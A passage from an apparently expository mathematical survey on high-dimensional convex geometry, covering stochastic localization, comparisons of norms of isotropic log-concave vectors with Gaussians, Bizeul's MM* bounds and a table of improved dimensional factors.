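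The Poincaré constant enters through stochastic localization. Let θ_t, a_t and A_t again be the observer's path, best guess and remaining covariance, and set r = t/(1+t) and Γ_r = (1+t)A_t. If X is Gaussian, Γ_r is always the identity. In general,

D(X) = ½∫_0^1 E|Γ_r − Id|²/(1−r) dr,

while for two copies of X with λ = 1/2,

gain ≥ (ξ/4)·∫_ξ^1 E|Γ_r − EΓ_r|²/(1−r) dr for every ξ between 0 and 1.

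D(X) depends on how far Γ_r is from the identity, while the gain depends on how much Γ_r fluctuates around its mean. The difficult case is when Γ_r hardly fluctuates but is far from the identity.

We can exclude it using the vector v_r = (1+t)a_t − θ_t, which has mean zero. D(X) is half the integral of E|v_r|² over r from 0 to 1. The derivative of v_r with respect to the rescaled observation (1−r)θ_t is (Γ_r − Id)/(1−r), so the Poincaré inequality bounds E|v_r|² by a multiple of E|Γ_r − Id|²/(1−r)², which is the rate at which E|v_r|² grows. E|v_r|² must therefore grow quickly from zero, so times before a suitable ξ contribute little to D(X). This also keeps the mean of Γ_r close to the identity at early times.

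The components of v_r are not quadratic forms in general, so neither the thin-shell theorem nor Letwin's inequality can replace the Poincaré inequality here. For the slicing problem, Klartag and Lehec (2024) used the same lower bound on the gain in *Affirmative Resolution of Bourgain's Slicing Problem using Guan's Bound*. They only had to show that D(X) is at most of order n, so they could bound E|v_r|² at the starting time by a multiple of n and accept the error. In a stability theorem, D(X) may be much smaller than n, so an error of order n would make the result useless.

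### Norms of random vectors

How large is a norm of X on average, compared with the same norm of a standard Gaussian vector G? The answer is the same to within a factor of order √(log n):

E‖G‖/(C√(log n)) ≤ E‖X‖ ≤ C√(log n)·E‖G‖

for every isotropic log-concave X in dimension n ≥ 2. This also holds for gauges, which are like norms except that x and −x may have different values. Bizeul (2026), in *Optimal MM\*, bounds for convex bodies*, credits the upper bound to Eldan and Lehec and the lower bound to Bizeul and Klartag.

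Neither logarithmic factor can be removed, as the largest absolute value of a coordinate shows. Its mean is of order √(log n) for the Gaussian and log n for the product of centred exponentials, but it stays bounded for the isotropic cube as n grows.

Both original estimates also contained the third-moment parameter κ_3, the largest value of |κ_3(u)| over unit vectors u. Eldan had shown in 2012 that

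κ_3 ≤ C·√(σ_1²/1 + σ_2²/2 + … + σ_n²/n).

Even with the thin-shell theorem, the right side is of order √(log n). The bound κ_3² ≤ 8, which follows from Letwin's inequality and Cauchy–Schwarz, removed this factor in July 2026. The KLS conjecture, proved three months later, gives κ_3² ≤ 100 by the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument.

### Mean width and the MM* estimate

The support function h_K(u) is the largest value of ⟨x, u⟩ over x in K, so it measures how far K extends in the direction u. Its average over all unit vectors is M*(K), which is half the average width of K. The gauge ‖u‖_K is the smallest factor by which K can be scaled and still contain u. For a unit vector u, this is one over the distance from the origin to the boundary of K in the direction u. The average of the gauge over all unit vectors is M(K). For a ball of radius r centered at the origin, M* is r and M is 1/r. For every convex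 body with the origin inside it, M·M* is at least one.

For an isotropic convex body, Bizeul's paper gives

M*(K) ≤ C√(n log n), M(K) ≤ C√(log n / n) and M(K)·M*(K) ≤ C log n.

The bound on M comes from combining Bizeul and Klartag's work with the bound on κ_3. The bound on M* is new. The best earlier bound, due to Emanuel Milman, was of order √n·(log n)². Gilles Pisier had proved a bound of order log n on the product MM* for symmetric bodies in a suitable position. For general bodies in isotropic position, Bizeul and Klartag had reached only (log n)³. At the same time as Bizeul, Paouris and Pathak proved sharp bounds on M and M* for bodies in a different position, in *Optimal mean width and metric entropy estimates for convex bodies* (2026).

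In 10,000 dimensions, the standard examples have roughly these values. The cross-polytope is the higher-dimensional octahedron, the set of points whose coordinates have absolute values that add up to at most a fixed number.

| Isotropic body, n = 10,000 | M* | M | M·M* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean ball | 100 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
| Cube | 138 | 0.023 | 3.2 |
| Cross-polytope | 284 | 0.011 | 3.2 |
| Product of a cube and a cross-polytope, 5,000 dimensions each | 205 | 0.022 | 4.6 |
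| Regular simplex | 385 | 0.039 | 14.8 |

Bizeul's main new step is an inequality for every convex body K with its centre of mass at the origin. If X is a uniform point of K, then

(E h_K(G))² ≤ 2n·E h_K(X).

The proof adds Gaussian noise to X and follows F(t) = E h_K(X + √t·G). The gradient of h_K lies in K, and so does its average over the noise, because K is convex. Given this, applying the divergence theorem twice shows that F grows at a rate of at most n/2, so F(t) ≤ E h_K(X) + nt/2. Jensen's inequality gives F(t) ≥ √t·E h_K(G), because X has mean zero. Comparing the two bounds at t = 2·E h_K(X)/n proves the inequality.

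Now let K be isotropic. Since h_K is a gauge, the comparison of norms gives E h_K(X) ≤ C√(log n)·E h_K(G). Substituting this and cancelling one factor of E h_K(G) leaves

E h_K(G) ≤ 2C·n·√(log n).

The left side is approximately √n·M*(K), which gives the bound on M*. The proof uses only one deep result about log-concave measures, the bound on κ_3, so it does not need KLS.

The three orders of growth are optimal in two senses. First, none of them can be lowered for all bodies in isotropic position. The cube attains the order for M, the cross-polytope attains it for M*, and the product of these two bodies attains it for M·M*. Second, Bizeul shows that even if one may shift and stretch each body freely while keeping its volume equal to that of the unit ball, the worst values of M and M* are still of order √(log n). Bizeul uses the slicing theorem to show that the isotropic position attains this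 order for M*. For the simplex, M·M* is at least of order log n in every position.

Symmetric bodies may allow a smaller product. Each is conjectured to have a position with M·M* ≤ C√(log n), and the cube rules out any smaller order. A proof would have to use a position other than the isotropic one, because the product of a cube and a cross-polytope has M·M* of order log n in isotropic position. Shrinking the cross-polytope by a factor of √(log n) lowers this to order √(log n).

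The estimates have two further consequences. First, any two convex bodies in n dimensions are within a factor of Cn log n of each other in Banach–Mazur distance, meaning that one can shift and linearly transform the first body so that it fits inside the second and, when enlarged by that factor, contains the second. Second, for every convex body that contains no point with integer coordinates, there is a nonzero integer vector z for which ⟨x, z⟩ varies by at most Cn log n over the body. Reis and Rothvoss had proved this second result with n(log n)² in place of n log n, in work on integer programming.

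The table lists the factors that depend on dimension, leaving out constants and powers of R.

| Theorem | Old factor | New factor | What removed the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunn–Minkowski, Wasserstein distance | n^(1/4)·√σ_n | n^(1/4) | thin-shell theorem, 2025 |
| Brunn–Minkowski, covariances | s_n·√(log n) | 1 | Letwin's inequality, July 2026 |
| Brunn–Minkowski, distance of most of T from K | n^(4/9+ε)·L_K | n^ε | Chen's bound on ψ_n, 2020 |
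| Shannon–Stam, gain for isotropic vectors | 1/C_P³ | 1 | KLS theorem, October 2026 |
| Norm of X compared with a Gaussian | √(log n) and a factor depending on κ_3 | √(log n) | quadratic-form bound, July 2026 |
| M* in isotropic position | √n·(log n)² | √(n log n) | quadratic-form bound and Bizeul's inequality, July 2026 |
| M·M* in isotropic position | (log n)³ | log n | quadratic-form bound and Bizeul's inequality, July 2026 |
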